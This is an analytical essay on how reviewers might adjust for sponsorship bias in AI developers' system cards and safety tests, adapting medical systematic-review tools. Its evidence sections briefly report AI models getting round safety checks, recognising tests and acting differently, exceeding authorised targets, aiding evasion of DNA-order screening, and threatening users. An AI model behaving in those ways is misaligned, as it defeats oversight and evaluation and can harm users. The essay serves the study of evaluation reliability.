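# Adjusting for sponsorship bias in the safety and capability evidence that AI developers publish

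## What AI developers publish about their own models, and how reviewers combine evidence

Sponsorship bias is a systematic tilt in a study's results or conclusions towards the interests of whoever paid for it or ran it. The term comes from medicine, where industry pays for about 69% of drug trials, according to Lundh and Hróbjartsson's *Tool for Addressing Conflicts of Interest in Trials (TACIT)* (2019). AI developers are in a similar position because they design, run and report most of the published tests of their own models.

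Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. In its *System Card* (2026) for the model, the company concluded "with some uncertainty" that the model does not cross CB-2, a threshold for chemical and biological weapons. A model would cross it if it could replace the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a new weapon of this kind.

Some of the evidence is reassuring. Biology experts who tried to plan attacks with the model's help gave that help a median score of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, meaning it saves an expert meaningful time, and no expert has yet rated a model as equal to a world-leading specialist. A 16-hour exercise on protecting a crop from an engineered disease was less reassuring, because teams with a plant disease specialist only marginally outscored teams with a general microbiologist, and the graders could not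 reliably tell the two apart. Anthropic's verdict relies on weaknesses that its testers described in words: few new ideas, poor strategic judgement, and mistakes that take an expert to catch.

Anthropic wrote the threshold, ran most of the tests, weighed the results and sells the model, which raises the question of how much a reader should believe its verdict. In November the company reached the same verdict about the successor model, Mythos 5.2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with that verdict but asked what higher number would have triggered the threshold.

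### The documents and the claims in them

Developers report tests of a model in a system card, usually at release. Anthropic's runs to more than 200 pages and covers seven areas, from weapons and hacking to the model's own welfare. In a separate document, the safety framework, a developer sets out which test results trigger which precautions. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI uses the grades High and Critical for several categories of danger. In November 2026 it placed GPT-6.2 Astra at Critical for cybersecurity and at High for biology and chemistry, in a passage quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Anthropic also publishes periodic risk reports, which cover all its models together and the threats and precautions as a whole.

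Most readers will see a benchmark table before they see any of these. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and developers often print their scores beside their rivals'. Anthropic says it generally took other developers' scores from those developers' publications or from public leaderboards, and ran only some of the tests itself. Two scores in the same row may therefore reflect different elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools, attempts and computing budget that testers use to draw out what a model can do.

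Developers make four kinds of claim in these documents, and they stand to gain something different from each. The incentive is simplest for capability claims, since high scores sell the product. In its September 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI reported 98% on the top tier of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems.

When a test measures dangerous capabilities, such as help with weapons, it is harder to tell which result the developer would prefer. A result below the threshold spares the developer some precautions, but a result above it can also help advertise the model. OpenAI introduced the GPT-6.2 models as its most capable yet for cybersecurity tasks in the same card in which it reported the Critical grade.

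The safeguards that keep people from misusing a model's capabilities come in layers, and a test of one layer can mislead about another. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), by the biosecurity group SecureBio, describes an early variant that ran without OpenAI's separate filters and rarely refused requests for help evading the screening of DNA orders. After SecureBio told OpenAI, the company supplied a new variant that refused every such request. Variants with the full production safeguards had refused throughout. Whether the model refused therefore depended on the configuration tested, and that configuration changed within about two weeks.

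The remaining kind of claim is about whether the model deceives users, exceeds its instructions or works around controls. Anthropic reported that it caught Mythos 5.1 getting round safety checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. Such conduct is hard to test because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's own analysis found signs in 43% of audit transcripts that this recognition had shaped a substantive choice. The forum writer cheema (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company offered little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, this changed the model's behaviour.

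### How a systematic review works

Medicine's main method for weighing the evidence from many studies is the systematic review, in which reviewers search for all studies on a question using rules they set in advance. They first define the question by specifying the patients, treatment, comparison and outcome. Then they search databases and trial registers for every study that fits. Two people usually screen the results separately, so that one reviewer's preferences do not decide which studies are included, and they extract the same items from every study they keep.

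The reviewers next appraise each study's risk of bias, which is how likely its design or conduct is to have distorted the result. Cochrane, the international network that produces many of medicine's systematic reviews, has a standard tool for this with five headings: randomisation, departures from the intended treatment, missing outcome data, measurement of the outcome, and selection of which result to report. The tool has no heading for who paid for the trial.

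Finally, if the studies are similar enough, the reviewers statistically combine their results into one estimate, which is called meta-analysis. Otherwise, they summarize the results together in words. They state how certain they are of the answer and usually add sensitivity analyses, repeating the calculation with some studies or assumptions changed to see whether the answer holds.

Reviewers treat funding as a conflict of interest. Lundh and Hróbjartsson use the 2009 definition from the Institute of Medicine, a US advisory body, which describes a conflict of interest as circumstances that create a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence judgement about a primary one. For a drug trial, the primary interest is finding out whether the drug works, and the secondary one may be profit. A person can have a conflict and never act on it, as Bosten and Kleinberg (2025) stress in *Conflicts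 of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*. They counted company affiliations in 58,687 papers on language processing, the field from which today's chatbots grew. Just under 28% of all the papers had at least one author from industry, as did more than a third of those from 2024. A reviewer who turns from the developers' documents to the academic literature will therefore still find work by company authors.

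### Pooling two studies

Suppose a drug's maker and a university each run a trial of the same drug against a placebo and count how many patients relapse.

| Trial | Relapsed on drug | Relapsed on placebo | Odds ratio | Log odds ratio | Standard error | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maker's | 80 of 200 | 120 of 200 | 0.44 | −0.811 | 0.204 | 24 |
| University's | 25 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.400 | 6.25 |

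Each trial yields an effect estimate, which measures how much the drug changes the outcome and is here an odds ratio. The odds of relapse are the number of patients who relapsed divided by the number who did not. In the maker's trial, the odds are 80/120 on the drug and 120/80 on the placebo, so the odds ratio is 0.44. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference, and anything below 1 favours the drug. Statisticians work with the logarithm of the ratio because halving and doubling the odds then lie equally far from zero.

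The standard error measures how far an estimate would typically stray by chance if someone repeated the trial many times, and it is smaller in bigger trials. For a log odds ratio, it is the square root of 1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d, where a, b, c and d are the numbers of patients who did and did not relapse in each group.

Inverse-variance weighting gives each trial a weight of one divided by its squared standard error, which is how the table arrives at 24 and 6.25. The pooled log odds ratio is the weighted average:

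(24 × −0.811 + 6.25 × 0) / (24 + 6.25) = −0.643

Converted back, that is an odds ratio of 0.53, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.37 to 0.75. On this reckoning the drug works.

But the two trials disagree, which the average doesn't show. Heterogeneity is variation between studies' results beyond what chance would produce. A common measure of it, I², is 69% here, meaning that chance doesn't explain roughly 69% of the variation, though the figure is very rough with only two trials. A reviewer can allow for heterogeneity with a random-effects model, which assumes that the true effect differs from trial to trial and adds an estimate of that spread to each trial's variance. This makes the weights more even, moves the pooled odds ratio to 0.62 and widens the interval to between 0.28 and 1.35, so the data no longer rule out the possibility that the drug has no effect.

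This arithmetic does not correct for sponsorship bias, because the standard error measures only chance. The maker's trial has 79% of the weight in the simple average, so if some choice of the maker's lowered the trial's log odds ratio, 79% of that reduction would carry into the pooled answer. A larger trial would pass on more of the reduction while narrowing the interval.

### How a sponsor can tilt evidence without fraud

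Lundh and Hróbjartsson reproduce a list, from the debate in medicine, of ways sponsorship can bias a study, including inferior comparators, biased coding of outcomes, slanted analysis and selective publication. Bosten and Kleinberg add that research agendas can drift towards what is commercially useful and that researchers can present results with more certainty than they warrant. Each of these has a counterpart in AI testing, and an honest developer could make any of these choices for a decent reason.

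Bias can first enter through the choice of question. A drug maker can study the outcome on which its drug is likely to do best, and an AI developer can similarly decide which tests to run and which to retire. Anthropic plans to drop a test of whether models can design DNA fragments that evade screening, arguing that the scores are weak evidence of whether the designs would work in a laboratory. That may well be right, but the company is still choosing which tests to run on its own models.

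A trial can also make a drug look better by comparing it with too low a dose of a rival. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra went beyond its authorised target in 0% of cases in a test OpenAI had built, compared with 48% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which was tested without its production safeguards. The difference might have been smaller if OpenAI had compared Astra with a competitor's current model, or with Sol as customers used it.

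When running an AI test, a developer can influence the result mainly through elicitation, meaning how testers draw out the model's abilities. Anthropic's outside experts had web search and research tools, and mostly worked with an earlier version of Mythos 5.1 trained without the usual safeguards. This was a cautious choice, since a model that keeps refusing will look less dangerous than it is. Fewer tools or fewer attempts would have produced a lower score, and a reader who saw only the score would not know why.

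Developers can also introduce bias when they interpret results. On a test of running influence campaigns, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored within the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test appeared to have hit its ceiling and the targets were simulated people. The objection to simulated targets would apply equally to a low score, but readers cannot know whether Anthropic would have raised it then.

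Bias from non-publication is the hardest kind to see from outside. The evaluator METR was given unusual access to study how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers. Readers at least know that something is missing, because METR had kept the right to tell them. Anthropic does not always use such powers. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) note in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their review altogether but redacted nothing.

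The wording of a developer's conclusions can also mislead readers. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra as the world's "most intelligent and aligned model". Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company added a caution that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". Anthropic wrote that METR's external testing of Mythos 5.1 was consistent with the company's own low estimate of the risk from automated AI research. METR (2026) had relied mainly on background trends and on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and ran only a small number of tests itself, so the agreement is less independent than a reader could easily assume. Bosten and Kleinberg observe that overstating uncertainty may also protect a company, which matters when the finding is unwelcome.

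Medical researchers have known about these routes for decades but have not agreed on what reviewers should do about them. Lundh and Hróbjartsson compared two reviews of antidepressant trials. In one, the reviewers found that industry funding made no substantial difference to the results, though they had few trials without such funding for comparison, and they rated much of the evidence as moderately certain. In the other, the reviewers judged all 131 trials to be at high risk of bias and rated the quality of the evidence as very low.

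There are five main views on how to adjust for sponsorship bias. Some reviewers treat funding as a source of bias in itself and rate a company's study lower even if its methods look sound. Their critics would judge the methods directly and search for unpublished results, arguing that funding can bias the evidence only through one or the other. Others think the source of funding matters less than who chose the test, ran it and decided what to publish. Statisticians have proposed estimating the size of the bias, subtracting it from the result and widening the margin of error to match. Advocates of registration want developers to publicly record the plan and main outcome measure of each test before anyone knows the result.

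## The view that funding is a source of bias in itself

Some reviewers hold that company funding should count against a study even when they can find nothing wrong with its methods. Lisa Bero, a professor at the University of Colorado who studies how corporate funding affects research, holds this view and wants reviewers to assess funding as a standard item, as they do randomisation and missing data.

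### Bero's argument

Bero (2018), in *Influences on evidence*, counts a characteristic of studies, such as who paid for them, as a source of bias if it is associated with their outcomes after allowing for the treatment and the methods. Reviewers already reason this way about blinding, which means keeping patients and assessors from knowing who received which treatment. Unblinded trials tend to exaggerate how well drugs work, so reviewers mark them down without having to show that anyone in a particular trial was swayed. Bero argues that funding should be handled the same way, citing evidence that includes a 2017 meta-analysis in which studies sponsored by a drug's maker were about 30% more likely to find the drug effective, although their methods were similar.

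This argument has a gap, because Bero also describes bias as deviation from the truth, and a difference between company studies and other studies does not show which group deviates. To address this, she cites cases in which researchers could check published papers against a fuller record. In one, she and her colleagues compared what companies had told the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about trials of 33 new drugs with what appeared in journals. The papers left out 41 primary outcomes (the results that a trial is chiefly meant to measure), none of which favoured the drug, and included 15 favourable outcomes that the companies had not reported to the FDA. The comparison shows that company papers made the drugs look better than the fuller record did, but because companies had sponsored all these trials, it cannot show whether university papers have less of this bias.

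Court cases gave her a closer look at how this happens. Internal documents about gabapentin, a drug that Pfizer and Parke-Davis were testing for unapproved uses, contained directions to publish only the trials with positive results. Of 20 trials, 12 were published, and in 8 of those the primary outcome differed from the one in the protocol, the plan written beforehand. A reviewer with only the published paper could not have seen the change, so the funder's name may be the only warning a reader gets in such a case.

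Bero argues that funding, unlike researchers' other interests, deserves an item because personal beliefs and experiences differ from one researcher to the next, while many researchers can have ties to the same company, which then pushes their results in the same direction. She calls this the "megaphone effect". It matters when studies are combined, because unrelated errors partly cancel out in an average but a shared bias does not. She also doesn't expect researchers to notice the bias in themselves. One told interviewers, "I have ties with all the companies, so I'm not influenced by any." She considers disclosure necessary but doesn't think it solves the problem, and she cites experiments in which it made financial advisers more biased.

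One of her findings fits the argument less well. She and her colleagues reviewed 35 studies of spin, meaning wording that makes results look better than they are. Nine of the studies looked for a link with industry funding or conflicts of interest and found none. She suggests this may be because spin is so common everywhere. Company funding is therefore not a reliable sign of every kind of bias.

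### How reviewers rate funding

Cochrane's original tool for randomised trials had a heading for other sources of bias, where reviewers could record concerns about a sponsor. The current version has no such heading, according to *The Cochrane risk of bias assessment tool 2 (RoB 2)*. Reviewers who want a funding item must add one themselves, which Sterne (2013) advises against in *Why the Cochrane risk of bias tool should not include funding source*.

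The "for-profit bias" rule is the bluntest version of this view. In *Tricyclic antidepressants versus 'active placebo', placebo or no intervention for adults*, Jørgensen, Juul and colleagues (2021) planned a review of an older class of antidepressants. They would look up every trial author's industry funding, and rate a trial at high risk of for-profit bias if industry sponsored any part of it, even by supplying the drug, or if even one author had any affiliation to industry. The 2023 protocol *The risks of adverse events with venlafaxine and mirtazapine* contains the same rule, and *Deep brain stimulation for neurological disorders* (2022) contains a very similar one.

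Jørgensen and colleagues kept their rating of for-profit bias separate from their overall rating of each trial. Under their scheme, a trial is at high risk overall if it raises even some concern under any of Cochrane's five headings, and the main conclusions rest only on low-risk results. If funding had been a sixth heading, every company trial would have been excluded from those conclusions. They planned instead to use the rating in a subgroup analysis, comparing the drugs' effect in trials without for-profit bias with the effect in all other trials, including those whose funding they could not establish.

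In the earlier example, the maker's trial had an odds ratio of 0.44 (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.66) and the university's had an odds ratio of 1.00 (0.46 to 2.19). Their log odds ratios differ by 0.811, with a standard error of √(0.204² + 0.400²) = 0.449. The gap is therefore 1.81 standard errors, and chance alone would produce one at least that large about 7% of the time. The reviewer would have reason to suspect bias but no proof of it. Even a clearer gap could come from another difference between the trials, such as the dose.

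Other reviewers look at what the funder did. *Immunomodulators and immunosuppressants for progressive multiple sclerosis*, a 2024 Cochrane review, rated an industry-funded trial at high risk of bias if the funder took part in handling and interpreting the data, helped to write the report or approved its final version. It did the same if industry employed the lead authors and the statisticians. Under this rule, industry funding alone does not put a trial at high risk.

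In environmental health, reviewers can use the Navigation Guide, a method that adapts medicine's systematic reviews to questions about pollutants and workplace hazards. *The effect of occupational exposure to welding fumes* describes it as building on Cochrane's standard methods. *Effects of Microplastic Exposure on Human Digestive, Reproductive, and Respiratory Health* (2024) lists conflict of interest as one of the guide's nine headings for human studies, with four possible ratings from low to high risk. For *The prevalence of occupational exposure to noise* (2021), reviewers applied that heading to 52 studies. They rated one high, because its authors had received money from Ford, five probably high, 17 probably low and 29 low. The heading did distinguish between studies here, because most had no interested funder.

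In 2014 the US National Academies advised the Environmental Protection Agency to consider funding when it assesses risk of bias in its reviews of chemical hazards, and in 2021 they told it to explain how it would detect and assess the effect of funding bias. *A science-based agenda for health-protective chemical assessments and decisions* (Woodruff, Rayasam and colleagues, 2023) quotes both passages and calls for funding and authors' conflicts to have a separate heading. Its best example is the weedkiller atrazine. Industry's animal studies of atrazine had no more methodological flaws than other studies, yet they were less likely to conclude that it was harmful.

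Two of their other examples are weaker support for this view. Industry studies of the herbicide paraquat mostly found no sign of the damage associated with Parkinson's disease, but government scientists traced this to experiments that were too short and doses that were too infrequent. A reviewer could have caught those flaws without knowing who paid for the studies. On glyphosate, the EPA relied almost entirely on unpublished industry studies, 99% of them negative, while the World Health Organization's cancer agency relied mostly on peer-reviewed studies, 70% of them positive. The two sets differ in publication as well as funding, and journals may prefer positive findings.

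Bero has also criticized a newer tool, ROBINS-E, for leaving out funding. In *The risk of bias in observational studies of exposures (ROBINS-E) tool*, Bero, Chartres and colleagues (2018) tried the July 2017 version on 74 studies of topics such as diet and drug harms, in which researchers observe people's exposures instead of assigning treatments. The tool's seven headings did not include funding or investigators' conflicts of interest. Bero and colleagues blamed the omission on a definition of bias that covers only errors arising from flawed methods.

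The same researchers objected that the tool bases a study's overall rating on its worst heading, so a study with one serious problem looks no better than a study with six. Their own proposal to add a funding item would run into this problem in such a tool, because a company study would get the worst overall rating however well it was done otherwise. A funding item makes more sense where reviewers report each heading separately.

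### Framing and missing questions

Funding can also affect reviews. Deborah Barnes and Bero compared reviews of the evidence on passive smoking. They found that reviews funded by the tobacco industry were about 90 times as likely as others to conclude that passive smoking is not harmful, and that the quality of the reviews' methods did not account for this (reported in Petticrew, Glover and colleagues, *The Commercial Determinants of Health and Evidence Synthesis (CODES)*, 2023).

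That figure is probably a ratio of odds, which can be much larger than a ratio of proportions. If 90% of one group of reviews and 10% of another called passive smoking harmless, the proportions would differ ninefold and the odds 81-fold. The gap is very large on either reading, but a ratio of proportions would mean that at most one in 90 of the other reviews reached the industry's conclusion.

Petticrew and colleagues wrote CODES to guide reviews of how companies affect health. They want reviewers to examine not only a study's methods but also how it frames its question and which questions and findings are absent. One of their examples is a review of drinking among gender and sexual minorities, paid for by a charity that the alcohol industry funds. The review covered how common drinking was and what might reduce it, but not what drives it, although a growing literature deals with the industry's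 marketing to these groups. Bero gives a similar example from tobacco, where an industry-supported research centre prioritised carpet fumes and other indoor pollutants over second-hand smoke.

Every study in such a programme could be accurate, so a reviewer who rates them one at a time will miss the problem. To find it, the reviewer needs a list of the questions that someone with no commercial interest would have asked. CODES also advises reviewers to record each study's funding and its authors' affiliations, not to treat a missing declaration as a declaration of no conflict, and to consider analysing studies separately by funder.

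For a system card, the list would include tests that the developer has dropped and effects that it noticed but did not measure, such as the effect of test recognition on Mythos 5.2, which cheema wanted Anthropic to measure.

### The same worry about AI research

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) apply the argument to AI in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, though they write about regulation rather than systematic reviews. They argue that companies facing regulation influence the evidence that regulators are told to wait for. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS 2023, a leading AI conference. Casper and colleagues also cite 2020 research in which a large majority of academic computer scientists had at some point worked for big technology companies or received money from them. They also found that five of the 17 people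 who wrote an article calling for evidence-based AI policy had company affiliations that the article did not disclose.

These figures show that companies are deeply involved in AI research, but not that their results are biased. Microsoft's handling of Bing Chat is closer to evidence of bias, because it is an example of selective disclosure. In February 2023 the chatbot threatened some users, and the company patched the problem but never published a report on it. Casper and colleagues add that lawyers commonly advise companies not to put dangers in writing, because the documents could be used against them in court. A funding item cannot make up for evidence that a company avoided creating. Casper and colleagues therefore want governments to require more evidence, for instance through incident reports and risk assessments by independent outsiders.

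Reviewers of AI research can recognize funding bias without telling readers how to adjust for it. In *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox*, Farrag (2026) reviewed 67 sources on AI coding tools and named several whose authors or funders had a commercial interest, including GitHub's studies of its own assistant, Copilot. Farrag considered GitHub's studies rigorous but relied on independent research where possible. Farrag also told readers to "weight vendor-funded findings accordingly", but gave no rule for doing so. The review sorts sources into four tiers, mainly by where they appeared, so a vendor's study could reach the top tier by passing peer review.

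The instruction is hard to follow in practice. In one of GitHub's studies, developers with Copilot finished their tasks about 55% faster, while in a 2025 trial by METR, experienced developers were 19% slower with the AI tools of the time. A reader might attribute the gap to funding, but Farrag attributes it to the kind of task, the age of the software and the developers' experience. With only one study on each side, weighting them differently could not show which explanation is right.

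### A system card under the funding rules

The for-profit rule is easy to apply to Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic paid for the tests and its staff wrote the document, so every developer-run test in it is at high risk of bias. The expert ratings, the crop exercise and the influence-campaign test all get this same mark, though they differ a good deal in how strong a conclusion they can support. The narrower rule from the multiple sclerosis review gives the same result, because Anthropic also analysed the data and approved the text.

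The rules differ more when they are applied to outside tests. In the table, the outside testers have no other ties to the industry.

| Rule | Developer-run test | Outside test with free early access | Outside test through a paid public account |
|---|---|---|---|
| For-profit rule | High risk | High risk, if access counts like a donated drug | Not high |
| Funder's-role rule | High risk | High risk only if access counts as funding and the developer helped with the analysis or report, or approved it | Not high |
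| Navigation Guide | High risk | High or probably high, if access counts as support | Low or probably low |

Outsiders cannot test an unreleased model unless the developer helps by giving them early access. SecureBio and METR both relied on such help. If the for-profit rule were applied strictly, their work would fall in the same class as the developers' own. Nearly everything published by the day of a release would then carry the same warning, and readers could not use it to choose between the tests.

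The rating also doesn't show the direction of the bias. Bero and colleagues expect industry studies of harmful exposures to lean towards finding no effect, and by analogy a developer's tests for dangerous capabilities should lean towards finding no danger. But a developer can also use a high score to advertise a model. Anthropic's 43% figure for test recognition in Mythos 5.2 would get the same rating, although the company had no obvious commercial reason to inflate it.

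Bero's side has a good reply to the objection that a funding item cannot rank tests. Woodruff and colleagues write that the item does not require reviewers to exclude company studies or discount them automatically. Reviewers would record funding as one possible bias among several, then consider how it affects the quality of the evidence as a whole. Medicine has a procedure for the second step called GRADE. Reviewers use it to rate their certainty in a body of evidence after considering risk of bias, disagreement between studies, imprecision and other weaknesses.

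On this view, a column of identical ratings is informative. If several unconnected groups test a model, bias in one group's results may show up as disagreement with the others. But if one company has run nearly all the tests, the results can agree and still all be biased in the same direction, so a large number of tests should reassure a reader less. A reviewer who held this view would keep every result in the Mythos 5.1 card and be less confident than Anthropic that the model does not cross CB-2.

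Reviewers have to judge how much less confident to be, and they can overdo it. Petticrew and colleagues warn against marking studies down until no good evidence seems to remain, since harmful industries have long used demands for perfect evidence to delay regulation. A company that opposes new rules could use a low rating for developers' tests in the same way, by arguing that the tests don't prove danger any more than they prove safety. Casper and colleagues answer that whether weak evidence justifies delay depends on the rule. It may be a reason to postpone limits on what developers can do with their systems, but it is also a reason to make them test, document and report more.

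## The view that reviewers should judge methods and search for missing results

Jonathan Sterne, a medical statistician at the University of Bristol, thinks reviewers shouldn't mark a trial down for its funding, because the bias in drug companies' trials comes mainly from the results they don't report and the treatments they choose for comparison. In his 2013 talk opposing a funding item, he pointed out that these trials are usually run by skilled, experienced people who follow detailed written procedures. He saw little evidence that they had worse methods or more fraud than other trials.

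Missing trials and a limited choice of comparison can each mislead readers even if every published number is correct. A meta-analysis goes wrong if it leaves out unfavourable trials, and a fair comparison with one painkiller can't tell a doctor which of about 30 to prescribe. Sterne therefore wants reviewers to judge each trial on its methods, judge the meta-analysis separately for missing results, and report conflicts of interest as context. If a company was involved, reviewers would search harder for unreported results and look closely at the comparison, but they wouldn't dismiss the evidence for that reason.

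### Vioxx and Tamiflu

Sterne's main example is Vioxx, a painkiller that Merck marketed as easier on the stomach than older anti-inflammatory drugs. In the VIGOR trial of 2000, Merck compared it with one of those drugs, naproxen. Patients on Vioxx had fewer ulcer complications but about five times the risk of a heart attack (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 14.5). All 13 principal authors worked for Merck or had financial ties to it, and they suggested that naproxen had protected patients' hearts.

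The trial compared only two drugs, so nobody could tell from its data whether naproxen prevented heart attacks or Vioxx caused them. Merck withdrew Vioxx in 2004, after another trial had shown a raised risk and about 80 million people had taken the drug. Sterne cites a 2006 meta-analysis that linked drugs of Vioxx's type to a moderate increase in heart attacks and similar events. High doses of ibuprofen and diclofenac carried a similar risk, but high doses of naproxen did not. So if the trial had compared Vioxx with diclofenac instead, Vioxx might have looked no worse than the drugs it was meant to replace.

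Merck's funding would have been a poor reason to discount VIGOR, because the trial contained the warning. Sterne says the results "were staring the scientific community in the face". McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, say Merck deliberately obscured worrying data during the same years. Both accounts can be right, since the VIGOR figures were already in print when Merck issued a press release in May 2001 about the drug's "favourable cardiovascular safety".

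Sterne uses the flu drug Tamiflu as his example of missing results. He saw little sense in rating its published trials at high risk of bias. He argued that the meta-analysis was biased because it almost certainly left out the negative trials.

The earlier example of a drug's maker and a university shows how this works. Suppose the maker had also run a second trial, in which 100 of 200 patients relapsed on the drug and 100 of 200 on the placebo, and had never published it. That trial has a log odds ratio of 0 and a weight of 25, so the pooled result of all three trials would be:

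(24 × −0.811 + 6.25 × 0 + 25 × 0) / (24 + 6.25 + 25) = −0.352

This is an odds ratio of 0.70, compared with 0.53 from the two published trials alone. Both published trials may be faultless, and marking either one down would not correct the average. Excluding the maker's published trial would overcorrect, because it would leave only the university's odds ratio of 1.00, so the reviewer needs the missing trial.

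### Whether company trials are well run

A random sample of 250 heart-disease trials from 2017 gives some support to Sterne's premise. Baasan, Freihat and colleagues (2022) rated the trials with Cochrane's older tool in *Methodological Quality and Risk of Bias Assessment of Cardiovascular Disease Research*. One of the tool's headings is allocation concealment, which means that staff who enrol patients cannot foresee which treatment the next one will get. Staff who can foresee it may steer healthier patients towards the drug they favour. Industry-funded trials were rated at low risk of bias more often than the others, both on this heading (84.9% against 63.9%) and on blinding of patients and staff (66.0% against 42.9%).

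The advantage was less clear across the tool as a whole. About 40% of industry trials and 25% of the others were at low risk on every heading, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.059). The comparison also counts 106 trials as industry-funded, but elsewhere the paper lists only 58 with money from drug or device companies, so the industry group probably includes trials with other private funders.

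The two groups had almost the same ratings for selective reporting, where Sterne expects companies to do worse. But Baasan and colleagues relied on published information and could not find a protocol or register entry for some trials. These ratings are therefore good evidence about how companies run trials and much weaker evidence about what they leave out.

### Cochrane's two tools

Sterne and colleagues introduced Cochrane's current tool for assessing risk of bias in randomised trials in *RoB 2* (2019). A reviewer applies it to one numerical result at a time, such as relapses after six months, rather than to a whole trial. The tool has five headings, and under each one the reviewer answers a few fairly factual questions with yes, probably yes, probably no, no, or no information. The answers lead to a rating of low risk, some concerns or high risk.

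The reviewer checks randomisation by asking whether chance decided who got which treatment and whether the order stayed hidden until patients had enrolled. To assess departures from the intended treatment, the reviewer asks whether patients and carers knew who was getting which treatment, and whether care changed because of the trial. For missing outcome data, the reviewer asks how many patients dropped out and whether they did so because they were doing badly or well. The reviewer also checks that the method of measurement suited the outcome and did not differ between the groups. To assess selection of the reported result, the reviewer checks whether the analysis followed a plan that the researchers had settled before they saw unblinded data. If it did not, they may have picked the best of several measurements or analyses.

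Reviewers need a different tool for results that researchers left out, because there is no number to rate. Sterne called for one in 2013, and Page, Sterne and colleagues (2023) published it in *ROB-ME*. Bero is also an author, so the two sides agree that missing results need their own assessment, though they disagree about funding.

A reviewer using ROB-ME first decides which meta-analyses to assess. For each one, the reviewer identifies studies that belong in it but whose results are missing, then considers whether there may be whole studies that nobody has found. Finally, the reviewer judges how likely it is that the missing evidence has biased the combined estimate. The risk of bias is greatest when results are missing because of what they showed. If a laboratory lost its data in a flood, the estimate would be less precise but not biased.

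Most of this work is searching for missing results. Sterne wanted guidance on using protocols, trial registers and regulators' files, which he considered much more important than funnel plots. In these charts, a gap among the small trials may mean that some are missing.

### What the questions become for an AI test

Most of RoB 2's headings have a counterpart in AI testing, as the table shows. Scaffolding is the software around a model that lets it use tools and work in steps, and a checkpoint is a version of the model saved during training.

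| RoB 2 heading | Counterpart in an AI test | What the reviewer needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Randomisation | None in most benchmarks, since every model gets the same questions. It applies where chance decides which people may use a model | How testers assigned people, in those studies only |
| Departures from the intended treatment | Changes to prompts, tools or scaffolding during testing, perhaps for one model only | Each change, the reason for it and its effect on the score |
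| Missing outcome data | Crashed runs, time-outs, refusals and dropped questions | How many there were and how testers scored them |
| Measurement of the outcome | Choice of answer format and of grader, which may be a person or another model | The format, the grading instructions and how well the grader agrees with experts |
| Selection of the reported result | Choice among checkpoints, numbers of attempts, settings and scoring rules | Everything the developer tried, with the scores, and any plan from before the test |

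Benchmarks lack random allocation, but they need it less than trials do. Trials need it because patients differ, and chance spreads the differences evenly between groups. Two models that answer the same 200 questions face the same difficulty. But they may still have had different help, so a fair benchmark comparison depends mostly on equal elicitation.

Equal elicitation is open to interpretation. In July 2026, government bodies from ten members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, including the US, the UK and the EU, issued guidance for outside evaluators. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) says that grading should always be the same for every model, but that prompts need not be. A prompt that suits one model may fail with another, so evaluators who want to know the most a model can do must find the prompt that works. Changing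 the dose halfway through a drug trial would count as a departure from the plan, but repeated changes may be planned in a capability test, so a reviewer has to judge whether the testers worked as hard on each model.

Two problems in AI testing have no clear place under RoB 2's headings. A model may have seen the questions during training, so a high score may reflect memory. It may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, as Anthropic found with Mythos 5.2. Patients always know they are in a trial, and RoB 2 covers whether they know which treatment they are getting. It does not cover whether they behave the same way outside the trial, which may be the most important question for tests of a model's conduct.

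ROB-ME is easy to adapt in principle. A reviewer could make a grid with a row for each test and a column for each of a developer's models. The rows would come from the developer's safety framework, its earlier system cards, rivals' system cards and outside testers' reports. An empty cell would mark a result to ask about, for example if the developer ran a test on its last three models but not on the new one. The grid would not show tests that the developer ran but never mentioned. Drug reviewers can look for unreported trials in public registers, which is why some people want AI developers to register their tests.

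### One virology score

In April 2025 OpenAI reported that its new model o3 scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test, in which a model has to work out what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. Its predecessor, o1, had also scored 59%. The result is old, but outsiders later repeated the comparison in a different format, which makes it a useful case. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) describe it in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*

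Suppose a reviewer is appraising the conclusion that o3 was no better than o1 at this task. Questions about randomisation don't apply. To assess departures from the plan, the reviewer would want to know whether both models had the same prompts, tools and computing budget. Reed and colleagues compared reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and found that none gave full details of elicitation, so the reviewer would answer "no information". The reviewer would give the same answer about missing data unless the report gives the number of refusals and failed runs.

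The result has a problem under the measurement heading. OpenAI used a multiple-choice format with one correct answer per question. SecureBio, which made the test, recommends a harder format in which the model must identify every correct answer. When SecureBio tested both models that way, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Scores on the easier format may have reached their ceiling, which would hide a real improvement. A reviewer who knew this would judge the format unsuitable for comparing the two models and rate the result at high risk of bias.

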